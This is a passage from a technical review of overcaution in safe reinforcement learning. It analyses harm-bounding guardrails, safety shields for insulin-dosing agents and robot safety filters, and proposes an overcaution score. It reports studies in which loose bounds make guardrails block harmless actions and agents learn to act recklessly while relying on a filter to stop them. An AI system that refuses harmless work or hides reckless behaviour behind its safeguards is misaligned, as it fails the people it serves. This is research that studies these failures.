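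To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $I^{\kappa}$ be the set of theories it keeps, $i^*$ the true theory, and $P(i^*)$ the probability of the true theory before any observations. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\kappa < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

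$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^*) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^{\kappa}} P(\text{harm} \mid i)$$

for every action at every time. The bound can fail with probability up to $\delta$, and it requires the true theory to be on the list from the start.

Taking the maximum is one reason the bound is loose. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the chance of harm under them is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.40 respectively. The weighted average is 0.032. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the guardrail drops the least probable theory and the bound is 0.02. With $\kappa = 0.04$, it keeps that theory and the bound rises to 0.40. If the limit is 0.1, that theory alone is then enough for the guardrail to block the action.

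The guarantee also requires $\kappa$ to be very small if there are many theories. With 1,024 equally probable theories and a 5% chance of failure, $\kappa$ must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The guardrail then keeps almost every theory that the evidence hasn't practically ruled out.

More data usually tightens the bound by making false theories less probable. But some false theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A strict guardrail can make this worse by rejecting the actions that would have produced the missing evidence.

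### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a *bandit*, a simple decision problem modelled on a slot machine, here with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either on or off. A hidden list marks which features count towards the reward, and a lever's average reward is the number of those features it has. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable and learns from the rewards it receives. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at the typical average reward of the best lever, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The most rewarding levers are therefore also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 turns but ends early if the guardrail rejects every lever, much as a crowd planner stops when no path looks safe.

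Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the results depended strongly on $\kappa$.

- With a lenient $\kappa$, close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected a lever and explosions were frequent. The extra risk raised the reward up to a point. When the limit $C$ was 0.1, early explosions began to reduce it.
- With a strict $\kappa$, close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every lever. There were few explosions and little reward, even when $C$ was larger.
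- Intermediate settings performed much like a guardrail that used the average over theories, sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions and sometimes the reverse.

For comparison, Bengio and colleagues included a guardrail that used the true chance of harm. At small values of $C$, the agent also had almost no explosions with this guardrail. The agent and the limit were the same, and the agent wasn't trained with the guardrail, so the strict guardrail's additional rejections came from its loose bound. At those limits, the additional rejections made the agent hardly any safer. This is one of the clearest cases of degenerate caution from a loose bound, though some of the looseness was unavoidable because a real guardrail never has access to the true theory.

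The limit on each action's risk also mattered. At $C = 0.1$, even the guardrail with perfect knowledge allowed many explosions. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 turns is 93%. A limit on each action can therefore be far too weak for a whole episode, however accurate the bound is.

The bounds were also loose in the wrong place. Bengio and colleagues found that lenient settings usually underestimated the danger of levers with a true 50% chance of exploding. The same settings overestimated danger quite often overall, so most of the overestimates must have been for safer levers. How often a guardrail overestimates danger is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

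The hidden list changed in every episode, but the agent's theories always included the right one, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when none of them is right. Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later guardrail for an AI system that answers questions by estimating probabilities. The guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm from releasing an answer with the predicted chance of harm from withholding it. If releasing the answer is riskier by more than a threshold, measured in log-odds, the system withholds it and may switch to a safe fallback.

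This comparison could prevent one kind of overcaution because it includes the risk of doing nothing. When delivery vans drive where the robot waits, waiting has a 5% risk and advancing has a 1% risk. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are about −2.9 for waiting and −4.6 for advancing, so advancing would pass even with a threshold of zero.

The later guardrail also relies on a single predicted probability, not on the most pessimistic plausible theory. This removes a major source of slack, but also the margin that the slack provided. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically understates harm, given certain assumptions about training and about how rare such predictors are. It does not address harm from ordinary prediction errors caused by too little data, although the 2024 bound was designed to cover much of that risk. The argument is theoretical, so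 nobody yet knows how often such a guardrail would withhold a harmless answer.

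## Insulin-dosing agents tested on unseen patients

Insulin dosing is a good test of learned caution because doing nothing is unsafe. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lets the body absorb glucose from the blood, so they must inject it. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand et al., 2025) points out that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. Injected insulin can't be removed, so the remedy for an overdose is to eat sugar. *Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes* (Umpierrez, Davis et al., 2024) lists missed insulin as a major cause of ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. In US studies, missed insulin accounted for 41% to 60% of adult cases.

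*Time in range* gives the usual clinical targets. Glucose should be between 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) more than 70% of the time, below 70 less than 4% of the time, and above 180 less than 25% of the time. An agent that withholds insulin leaves the patient's glucose too high, so it can't avoid every violation by doing nothing, as a simulated robot can by standing still.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off on one simulated adult. It compares an agent with no safety constraint, a Lagrangian agent, and a "barrier" agent that is penalised in training for each step that moves too quickly towards a limit. The Lagrangian and barrier agents both counted glucose below 90 mg/dL as too low, a threshold 20 mg/dL above the clinical limit.

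| Agent | Time below 70 | Time from 70 to 180 | Time above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 6.41% | 88.91% | 4.68% |
| Lagrangian | 0% | 89.23% | 10.77% |
| Barrier | 0% | 89.81% | 10.19% |

The agents' caution removed the lows and more than doubled the highs, though the highs stayed well within the clinical target. This caution was useful, but it came from strict limits, since neither agent used a sound bound. Across ten simulated adults, the time below 90 mg/dL fell from 15.6% with no constraint to 7.5% with the Lagrangian agent and 3.6% with the barrier agent. Baldisseri and colleagues don't make clear whether they retrained the agents for each adult, so these results are weak evidence of how the agents would perform on unseen patients.

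### One patient in training, nine in testing

Kwon and colleagues tested insulin-dosing agents on simulated patients not seen in training. Their simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetes with and without one. In type 2, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it weakly. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend a dose of insulin and an amount of carbohydrate to eat. Pumps also deliver a steady background supply that the agent doesn't control. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb it, and the agent can't observe either.

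The study covered eight safe learning algorithms, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods. For each combination of diabetes type and age group (children, adolescents and adults), each algorithm was trained on one patient in one-day episodes. The resulting policy then treated nine other patients from the same group for seven days, with no further training.

All eight algorithms had to keep the average daily cost below 100. The cost penalises lows more heavily than highs, so a steady glucose level of 60 mg/dL has about the same cost as one of 254. The limit was still lenient, because by the published formula a patient who spent the whole day at 64 mg/dL would have a cost of about 91.

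The table gives time in range and a *risk index*, which rises as glucose moves away from about 112 mg/dL in either direction.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.28% | 76.73% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.36% | 77.70% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08% | 75.42% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
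| CRPO | 84.94% | 74.50% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.29% | 75.20% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 82.98% | 74.09% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.79% | 74.43% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.74% | 38.75% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Every algorithm except PCPO lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range. All seven met Kwon and colleagues' standard of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5 on the training patients, but none met it on the new patients. Their control worsened but did not collapse, since they all stayed above the general clinical target of 70% time in range.

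The longer test can't explain the drop, because the results for the training patients also come from seven-day runs. But some of the new patients may be harder to treat. The study doesn't include a policy trained on each new patient for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from poor transfer.

### Too much insulin or too little

The seven better algorithms mostly failed by letting glucose fall too low. In all three types of patient, each of them caused more low events than high ones. With CPO, for example, the rates for type 1 patients were 12.4% for lows and 0.3% for highs. (These rates are not shares of time, because they don't add up to the time out of range.)

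The pattern was strongest in type 2 patients without a pump, where the agent's doses are the only injected insulin. In these patients, TRPO-Lagrangian had a rate of 20.8% for low-glucose events and 0.7% for high-glucose events. The agents' caution was therefore brittle rather than excessive. They had learned doses that suited one patient but were too large for others, even though their training penalised lows more than highs.

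PCPO failed in the opposite direction. It takes a step to raise reward and then moves the policy back towards the cost limit. Its rates of high events were 31% to 37%, compared with 7% to 8% for lows. PCPO seems to have dosed badly rather than simply withheld insulin to avoid lows, which would be degenerate caution, because it also caused lows in patients without a pump and its patients' glucose varied the most. It may also have recommended too much food.

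Kwon and colleagues describe PCPO's result as a training failure. The strictness of the limit can't explain the failure, because the other seven algorithms controlled the same patients well under the same limit. Poor optimisation or poor settings are more likely, especially as only the learning rates were tuned. PCPO's tiny improvement on new patients doesn't show that it generalises well, because it did so badly on the training patients that it could hardly get worse.

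### A shield that forecasts glucose

To reduce these failures without retraining, Kwon and colleagues added a shield that forecasts each patient's glucose for the next two hours. The forecasting model has learned a set of basic glucose curves and adapts to a new patient by finding the mix that best fits that patient's recent history.

At each decision, the shield takes the insulin doses that the policy is most likely to choose and pairs each with every possible meal size. It penalises a pair if forecast glucose falls below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. A similar margin applies at the upper end. The penalty lowers an action's probability without ruling it out. If a policy would choose a risky dose 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a penalty of 5, the smallest the main tests allowed, reduces the chance of the risky dose to about 6%.

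The margin gives a conditional guarantee. Let $\widehat{G}_\tau$ be the predicted glucose at time $\tau$ and $G_\tau$ the true value. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the model never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during the forecast. If an action passes the check at $70 + \varepsilon$, then with the same probability

$$G_\tau \;\ge\; \widehat{G}_\tau - \varepsilon \;\ge\; (70 + \varepsilon) - \varepsilon \;=\; 70$$

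throughout the two hours. With a margin of 10, $\varepsilon$ is 10.

Whether the condition holds depends on the patient. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at roughly twice the model's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL. In a test on unseen data, the average error was 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 13 for adults. Unless nearly all of these errors were underestimates, the model must often have overestimated glucose by more than 10 mg/dL. The margin was too small to support a strong guarantee for these patients.

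Another weakness is that the safety check covers only two hours, while insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully, according to Venugopalan and colleagues. A dose can therefore pass the check and still cause low blood glucose later. The shield can recommend food when it predicts this, but by then the guarantee for the original dose no longer applies.

### Why the shield switches off near the limit

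The predictive check runs only when glucose is at least 80 mg/dL. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and strongly favours a rescue meal. Between 60 and 80, the shield leaves most decisions to the policy.

This gap is surprising because patients in the lower half of that range already have low glucose. Kwon and colleagues explain that small amounts of noise made the shield overreact there, with repeated, unnecessary corrections such as more rescue carbohydrate. Another possible reason, judging from the check's formula, is that the forecast includes the present moment, so if glucose is 79, every action fails the 80 threshold. The shield would then have no useful way to choose between actions, like a crowd planner that finds every route blocked. The patient still has some protection in this range, because the simulator blocks insulin when the sensor reads below 70.

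### Gains and failures on new patients

The shield helped most with type 2 patients who had a pump. Time in range rose by 14.2 points to 93.0% with PPO-Lagrangian, and by 13.5 points to 95.1% with CPO. Without a pump, the gains ranged from 0.7 points with TRPO-Lagrangian to 11.8 with CRPO, and glucose became more variable with three of the algorithms. Kwon and colleagues attribute the increased variability to rescue meals, which raise glucose sharply.

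A further test pooled all the patients and found smaller gains of 1.3 to 9.2 points, even though it used the penalty that had worked best for each algorithm. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, the gains were 1.9 to 5.0 points.

The shield also discourages large insulin doses whenever glucose is between 70 and 180, regardless of the forecast. This rule, rather than the forecasting, could account for part of the improvement, since the policies' main fault was causing low glucose.

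Weak policies gained little from the shield in the main tests. PCPO's time in range barely changed for type 1 patients and rose by only 2 to 3 points for the others. CUP didn't improve for type 1 patients either. The shield chooses among doses that the policy favours, so it can't help much if they are all bad. With the simulated robots, too, small corrections worked only when the proposed action was already close to a safe one.

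### Fixed rules that caused swings

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed rules modelled on features of commercial insulin pumps. It forces a rescue meal when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, blocks extra insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a dose when glucose is above 250 unless the patient already has 2 units of active insulin. The table shows results for new patients with type 1 diabetes.

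| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Low events | High events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.73% | 12.43% | 0.34% | 4.82 |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.73% | 1.83% | 7.11% | 6.00 |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.92% | 5.52% | 0.17% | 3.23 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | None | 78.72% | 13.33% | 1.99% | 5.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Fixed rules | 73.15% | 3.47% | 14.17% | 9.35 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Predictive | 85.81% | 4.04% | 2.39% | 3.90 |

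The fixed rules prevented more low-glucose episodes than the predictive shield did, but they caused many more high-glucose episodes. The rules react only to the current state, while insulin and food take time to act, so rules that look cautious individually can together make glucose swing back and forth. A forced dose can push glucose too low, which triggers a rescue meal that pushes it too high again.

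How bad this is depends partly on the risk index, which is the average of

$$r = 10\,\Big(1.509\,\big[(\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big]\Big)^2.$$

Glucose levels of 70 and 180 both score about 7.7. The threshold for severe low glucose is 54, which scores 18.5, and the threshold for severe high glucose is 250, which scores 22.4. Lows are the more immediate danger, so a doctor worried mainly about sudden emergencies might still prefer the fixed rules for CPO, especially as the rules also raised CPO's time in range slightly. The rules' caution is harder to defend for PPO-Lagrangian because they lowered its time in range by more than 5 points.

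Simple limits can work much better when they are based on a competent controller. Venugopalan and colleagues let a neural network choose insulin doses but compare its total over the past three hours with what a simple, proven controller would have given. The network's total may exceed the controller's by up to three hours' worth of background insulin, and the system cuts any dose that would exceed this limit.

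In tests on 21 simulated patients, this limit reduced time in range by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on age group. When the researchers made the network give ten times the right dose, average time in range fell from 88% to zero without the limit, but only to 78% with it. The limit barely changes ordinary doses and becomes strict only when the network's doses are far from a reasonable plan. The simulations didn't change the patients' physiology, so they test protection against a bad algorithm rather than transfer to unfamiliar patients.

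To detect changes in physiology, the system compares the actual fall in glucose with the expected fall. If glucose falls over 30 mg/dL more than expected in half an hour, which suggests an overdose, the system stops automatic insulin. It can't safely leave insulin off indefinitely, so if the problem lasts more than two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing.

### Average limits and worst-case bounds

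Kwon and colleagues required their policies only to meet a limit on average cost for one patient. Their training used no loose bound, so the gap they found doesn't come from one. A worst-case bound over many possible patients would shape the doses differently.

Suppose two patients each have a glucose level of 250 mg/dL. Each unit of insulin lowers it by 40 in the training patient and by 60 in a new, more sensitive patient. An agent might learn the dose that suits the training patient, or it might give the largest dose that, given a bound on insulin sensitivity, keeps every patient's glucose at a safe level of 70 or above.

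| How the agent sets the dose | Dose | Training patient ends at | New patient ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims for 110 in the training patient | 3.5 units | 110 | 40 |
| Assumes a fall of at most 60 per unit | 3 units | 130 | 70 |
| Assumes a fall of at most 180 per unit | 1 unit | 210 | 190 |

Like most of the trained policies, the first agent gives a dose that is safe for the patient it knows and dangerous for the other. The tight bound keeps both patients in range. The loose bound is also sound, but it leaves both patients above 180 and prevents no lows that the tight bound doesn't already prevent. In this example, caution from a bound transfers to the new patient only because the bound covers that patient's sensitivity, and any slack beyond that leaves glucose needlessly high. Kwon and colleagues' experiments correspond to the first row.

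## Robots trained with a safety filter and moved to new environments

The glucose shield protected policies that had learned without it, whereas robotics researchers often keep a safety filter on throughout training so that the robot doesn't crash while it learns. The robot may then learn to avoid danger by itself, or it may learn to behave recklessly and rely on the filter to stop it. These behaviours can look the same until somebody switches the filter off or moves the robot somewhere the filter works poorly.

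### Control barrier functions

Many of these filters use a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

Suppose $h$ is the delivery robot's distance from a wall in metres, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 3 metres per second when it is 3 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away. The permitted speed shrinks with the distance, so a robot that follows the rule never touches the wall. If the policy proposes a higher speed, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one.

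This rule is based only on the present moment and assumes the robot can slow down as fast as the rule requires. If the brakes can remove only 1 metre per second each second, a robot moving at 3 metres per second needs 4.5 metres to stop. The rule permits that speed 3 metres from the wall, so the robot hits the wall at about 1.7 metres per second even at full braking. A backup filter checks whether the robot could still stop in time if it began braking now, which limits its speed at that distance to about 2.4 metres per second.

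A worst-case margin can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the robot is in the middle of a passage, with 1 metre free on each side, and its designers assume it may slide sideways at up to 1.2 metres per second. The robot must then steer left at 0.2 metres per second or more to satisfy the rule for the right-hand wall, and right at 0.2 or more to satisfy it for the left-hand wall. No command does both. If the robot never actually slides faster than 0.3 metres per second, standing still would satisfy the rule for both walls. The loose bound on sliding speed leaves the robot with no permitted action, as in the freezing robot problem.

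### Own caution or reliance on the filter

A safety filter can hide the consequences of recklessness. If the filter limits the robot to 0.5 metres per second near a wall, the robot moves at that speed and earns the same reward whether it proposes 0.6 or 3. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is to reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction.

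Three studies trained policies with a filter and then tested them with and without it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, many of them to dock a spacecraft. *Safety Filtering While Training* used a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The table gives success rates, except for the drone, where it gives reward out of a possible 250.

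| Task | Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reaching a goal | Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Docking in 2D | Filter | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | Filter | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Drone | Filter and small penalty | 214 | 31 |
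| Drone | Filter and penalty ten times as large | 211 | 211 |

The robot in Yang and colleagues' test learned very little caution from filtering alone. Once the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy that had never had one, which succeeded 51.4% of the time. Training without a filter but with a safety reward, which penalises proposed actions that break the barrier rule, gave a 91.9% success rate. Almost all the caution therefore came from the reward. The filter added more when the robot's movements were noisy. In that case, policies tested without a filter succeeded 91.7% of the time after training with both the filter and the reward, and 87.6% after training with the reward alone.

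Hamilton and colleagues found that whether an agent came to rely on the filter depended on the random seed, even when the training settings were identical. Penalising the filter's interventions made reliance less likely. The policies that did best without a filter had usually been trained without one, with a penalty for each safety violation. Among the filters, agents learned best with one that waited until the last moment and then switched to a backup controller. Filters that made small corrections earlier restricted exploration more, which Hamilton and colleagues think left the agent with less varied experience. This suggests that agents learn less when a filter intervenes earlier than necessary, although the filters also differed in how they intervened.

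The drone results show that reward alone is not enough to tell whether a policy has become cautious. With the larger penalty, removing the filter did not reduce the drone's reward, but every policy in the study violated its constraints without the filter, though less often when trained with larger penalties.

A robot's reliance on the filter matters less if the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that filtering need not limit final performance in this case. But the proof requires a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set, and it assumes that the environment stays the same.

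### SAFTER in unfamiliar rooms

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, trained a four-legged robot with a backup filter and then changed the environment. Ten times a second, the policy chooses how fast to walk forwards, step sideways and turn. The filter predicts how the robot would come to rest if it began stopping now. It checks this predicted motion at 20 moments over the next four seconds, each against 120 laser measurements of nearby obstacles. It also checks the present moment and the final resting position.

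To avoid enforcing thousands of rules separately, the filter combines the safety margins $c_1, \dots, c_N$ into a single number:

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\kappa c_i}.$$

This value is never larger than the smallest margin, so it errs towards caution, by at most $(\log N)/\kappa$. With about 2,760 margins and $\kappa = 50$, the difference is at most 0.16, equivalent to about 4.5 centimetres in front of the robot. The requirement that the robot come to rest 60 centimetres further from obstacles than its normal clearance adds much more caution. A robot 31 centimetres wide would need a passage about 2 metres wide to meet this requirement.

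The training maps had round obstacles of one size, arranged in rows. The low-shift map kept the rows but had more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas. The medium-shift map had narrower passages between the rows. The high-shift map had obstacles of several sizes, including a square one, and even narrower gaps. Each cell in the table below gives the percentages of 500 runs that ended in success, timeout and failure. A run failed if the robot hit an obstacle or the boundary wall, or fell over.

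| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2 / 0.0 / 65.8 | 20.8 / 0.0 / 79.2 | 17.4 / 0.0 / 82.6 |
| Filter that checks only the present | 69.0 / 0.0 / 31.0 | 48.4 / 0.0 / 51.6 | 33.8 / 0.0 / 66.2 |
| CBF-RL | 61.2 / 13.6 / 25.2 | 46.2 / 17.2 / 36.6 | 31.0 / 15.4 / 53.6 |
| SEA-Nav, another navigation method | 93.8 / 0.0 / 6.2 | 50.6 / 0.0 / 49.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 |
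| Backup filter with a numerical solver | 99.4 / 0.0 / 0.6 | 75.0 / 0.0 / 25.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 / 32.6 |
| SAFTER | 98.8 / 0.0 / 1.2 | 88.6 / 0.0 / 11.4 | 61.4 / 0.0 / 38.6 |

Checking whether the robot could still stop was clearly helpful. The version with a numerical solver uses the same backup check as SAFTER and did slightly better under high shift, so the benefit doesn't depend on SAFTER's formula. The extra caution was useful and added fairly little time. On the low-shift map, SAFTER's successful runs took 30.7 seconds on average, compared with 26.9 for the filter that checks only the present. Cinun and Hu didn't vary the filter's slack, so we can't attribute the improvement to looseness.

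SAFTER never timed out in these tests, despite its generous margins. When it failed under high shift, it was not cautious enough, even with the filter on. The safety proof applies to a simplified model that checks continuously, whereas the real filter updates ten times a second and tests the stopping path only at selected moments. The proof also doesn't cover obstacles the laser misses or legs that don't follow commands exactly. On a real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of trials on two maps, with 30 trials on each. The best rival methods reached 63.3% and 16.7%.

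### Learning through the filter

Part of SAFTER's robustness came from how the policy learned from corrections. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates the value of the action the robot actually carries out. The policy then changes its proposals in whatever direction would improve that action. To find the direction, it needs to know how a change in the proposal alters the filter's output. When the filter is active, the main part of this relationship is the matrix

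$$I - \frac{a a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2},$$

where $a$ is the direction in which commands affect the safety margin fastest. The matrix removes any change along $a$, because the filter would cancel it.

Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead and the critic assigns a higher value to moving 1 unit faster forwards and 0.2 units faster to the left. The filter blocks the forward part, so the correct update changes only the sideways command, and the robot learns to go round the obstacle. An update that ignores the filter mostly increases the forward command. The robot's movement hardly changes, but the policy learns to give larger forward commands, which the filter blocks.

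Cinun and Hu tested this by replacing the matrix with $I$ during learning, as if the filter passed every change through, but left the filter itself unchanged. They also trained versions without the penalty for corrections. The table gives success rates.

| Update | Penalty for corrections | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Ignores the filter's effect | Yes | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
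| Correct | No | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| Ignores the filter's effect | No | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

The filter's rules and slack were identical in every row, so the drop from 61.4% to 6.2% is a failure of optimisation. Almost all the extra failures were crashes or falls. A filter that stays the same between training and use can therefore protect one policy far better than another.

Removing the penalty lowered success slightly under low shift but raised it by 14.8 points under high shift, where the failure rate dropped from 38.6% to 20.6% and 3.2% of runs timed out. In the earlier studies, the penalty reduced reliance on the filter, which matters if somebody removes the filter. A policy that gets corrected more often may be safer when the filter stays on in an unfamiliar place.

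Even the correct update gives the policy no reason to make a reckless proposal milder, because the filter turns both versions into the same action. Markgraf and colleagues show that this loss of information does more harm when the policy learns through the filter, as in SAFTER, than when the filter is treated as part of the environment and the critic learns the value of each proposal. With suitable penalties, learning through the filter can match or beat the second approach. SAFTER's test shows that a correct update is better than a wrong one, but not that learning through the filter is the best choice.

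### A critic that predicts falls

SAFTER needs a model of how the robot stops. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) instead trains networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for a set number of steps. Five networks make separate predictions, and the filter relies on the more pessimistic ones. The filter has no sound bound because these learned predictions are not guaranteed to be correct.

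The amount by which the networks disagree, $\sigma$, serves as a measure of uncertainty. If a proposed action $u^0$ fails the test $a^{\top}u \ge c$, the filter changes it to

$$u^0 + \frac{c - a^{\top}u^0}{\|a\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\,a.$$

Here $a$ is the direction that raises predicted safety fastest. Uncertainty makes the filter intervene sooner because predictions are more pessimistic, but a larger $\sigma$ also makes each correction smaller. With the published setting of $\lambda = 1{,}000$, this reduction is slight unless the action hardly affects predicted safety.

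Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground under varied physical conditions, then tested it on flat and uneven ground. In the tests, they added either large random errors to its actions or pushes twice as strong as in training, with increasing frequency. In a sample run on uneven ground, the networks' outputs differed most in unfamiliar states. Predicted safety dropped at the same moments, and the filter made most of its corrections then.

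An ordinary policy without a filter failed quickly even when action errors were rare, and its reward fell almost to zero. A filter that looked one step ahead helped, and the new critic succeeded most often as errors became more frequent. Pushes reduced success and reward more gradually, and the methods ranked in the same order. The critic's caution was mostly useful because it prevented falls while the robot kept walking.

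Ju and colleagues compared filters that looked 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps ahead and found that 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. The 50-step filter intervened too often when conditions differed from training, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. They attribute this to longer-range predictions being harder to learn and fitting the training conditions too closely. But the 50-step filter is also stricter, because the robot must be expected to stay upright for longer, so the test doesn't show how much of the extra intervention came from strictness and how much from overestimating danger.

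A variant that predicted the robot's next state with a standard physics model gave a clearer example of a false alarm. On uneven ground with strong pushes, its safety estimate once fell to about 0.5, while the value for the state the robot actually reached stayed near 1. The filter made unnecessary corrections because its physics model no longer matched the ground.

Unfamiliar terrain also made the main critic miss more dangers, so rising uncertainty did not guarantee enough caution. The share of unsafe episodes it classified as safe rose from 8.0% on flat ground to 17.6% on uneven ground, while the share of safe episodes it classified as unsafe fell from 7.4% to 6.1%. These rates are only a rough guide because they are hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy of about 60% in the same comparison.

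### Removing the filter in a new environment

Cinun and Hu tested their policies with the filter switched off only on the training maps. SAFTER's success rate fell from 99.7% to 95.1%, while that of the policy trained with a filter that checks only the present fell from 90.1% to 76.6%. SAFTER's policy had clearly learned to handle those maps without help. It is less clear how much the filter contributed to this, because a policy trained without one also reached 90% success during training, though it needed more practice.

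Ju and colleagues train their policy to imitate the filter's corrections, which should reduce its reliance on the filter, but they report no test with the filter removed. Yang and colleagues come closest to testing learned caution in a new environment. They trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a filter and a safety reward, then ran it in the real world without the filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed indoor and outdoor stairs of different sizes. They give no success rates for these trials and no comparison with a humanoid trained on the safety reward alone, so the filter's contribution to that caution is unknown.

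## Measuring harmful overcaution

A count of violations favours a simulated robot that stands still over one that attempts the task and makes a few mistakes. Average reward alone can't identify overcaution either. CPO's robot earned 0.96 points on Car Circle, which could mean that the task is almost impossible to do safely or that the robot hardly attempted it. Its caution looks excessive only because another robot earned 7.5 points with equally few violations. A measure of overcaution therefore has to compare an agent with one that does the task as well as safety permits, and with one that does nothing.

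### An overcaution score

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy $\pi$. Let $\pi_0$ be a policy that does nothing, and $\pi^{*}_d$ the best known policy whose true risk is within the limit $d$. An overcaution score can then be defined as

$$O(\pi) = \frac{J(\pi^{*}_d) - J(\pi)}{J(\pi^{*}_d) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

A score of 0 means the agent does as well as the best known safe policy, and a score of 1 means it does only as well as an idle one. An agent that earns less than an idle one scores above 1.

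On Car Circle, doing nothing earns zero, because the reward in Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* is proportional to the robot's speed around the circle. With SB-TRPO's 7.5 as the reference, CPO's score is

$$\frac{7.5 - 0.96}{7.5 - 0} = 0.87.$$

The reference depends on the limit. The table uses the safe rewards and safety probabilities that Wagner and colleagues report for all their algorithms.

| Episodes allowed to have a violation | Best known policy | Its reward | CPO's score | SB-TRPO's score |
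|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 5% | FOCOPS | 8.1 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 10% | RCPO | 10 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 20% | TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 | 0.91 | 0.32 |

CPO is overcautious under all of these limits. SB-TRPO behaves the same in every row, but it looks ideal under the strictest limit and somewhat overcautious under the most lenient.

The score measures only lost reward, so true risk should be reported alongside it. When the delivery robot takes the detour, it scores 0.4 and halves its risk, which may be worthwhile. Waiting scores 1 both before the vans arrive and afterwards, when it has become the robot's most dangerous option.

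### Weaknesses of the score

On Hopper Velocity, CPO earned a reward of 880 and SB-TRPO earned 860, both without violations. With SB-TRPO as the reference, and assuming that doing nothing earns zero, CPO's score is −0.02, which suggests no overcaution. However, both the choice of reference and the assumption of zero reward are doubtful.

Besides its point for each upright step, the hopper earns its forward speed, minus a small charge for effort, according to Farama Foundation's *Hopper*. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. A hopper that balanced on the spot would therefore earn about 1,000 points, more than CPO's robot did. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* sets the speed limit at 0.7402, so a hopper that always moved just below the limit would earn about 1,740. (That is a ceiling, since a hopping robot's speed varies, but the OmniSafe run that earned 1,646 at a very low cost came close.)

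| Reference | Reward for doing nothing | CPO's score |
|---|---|---|
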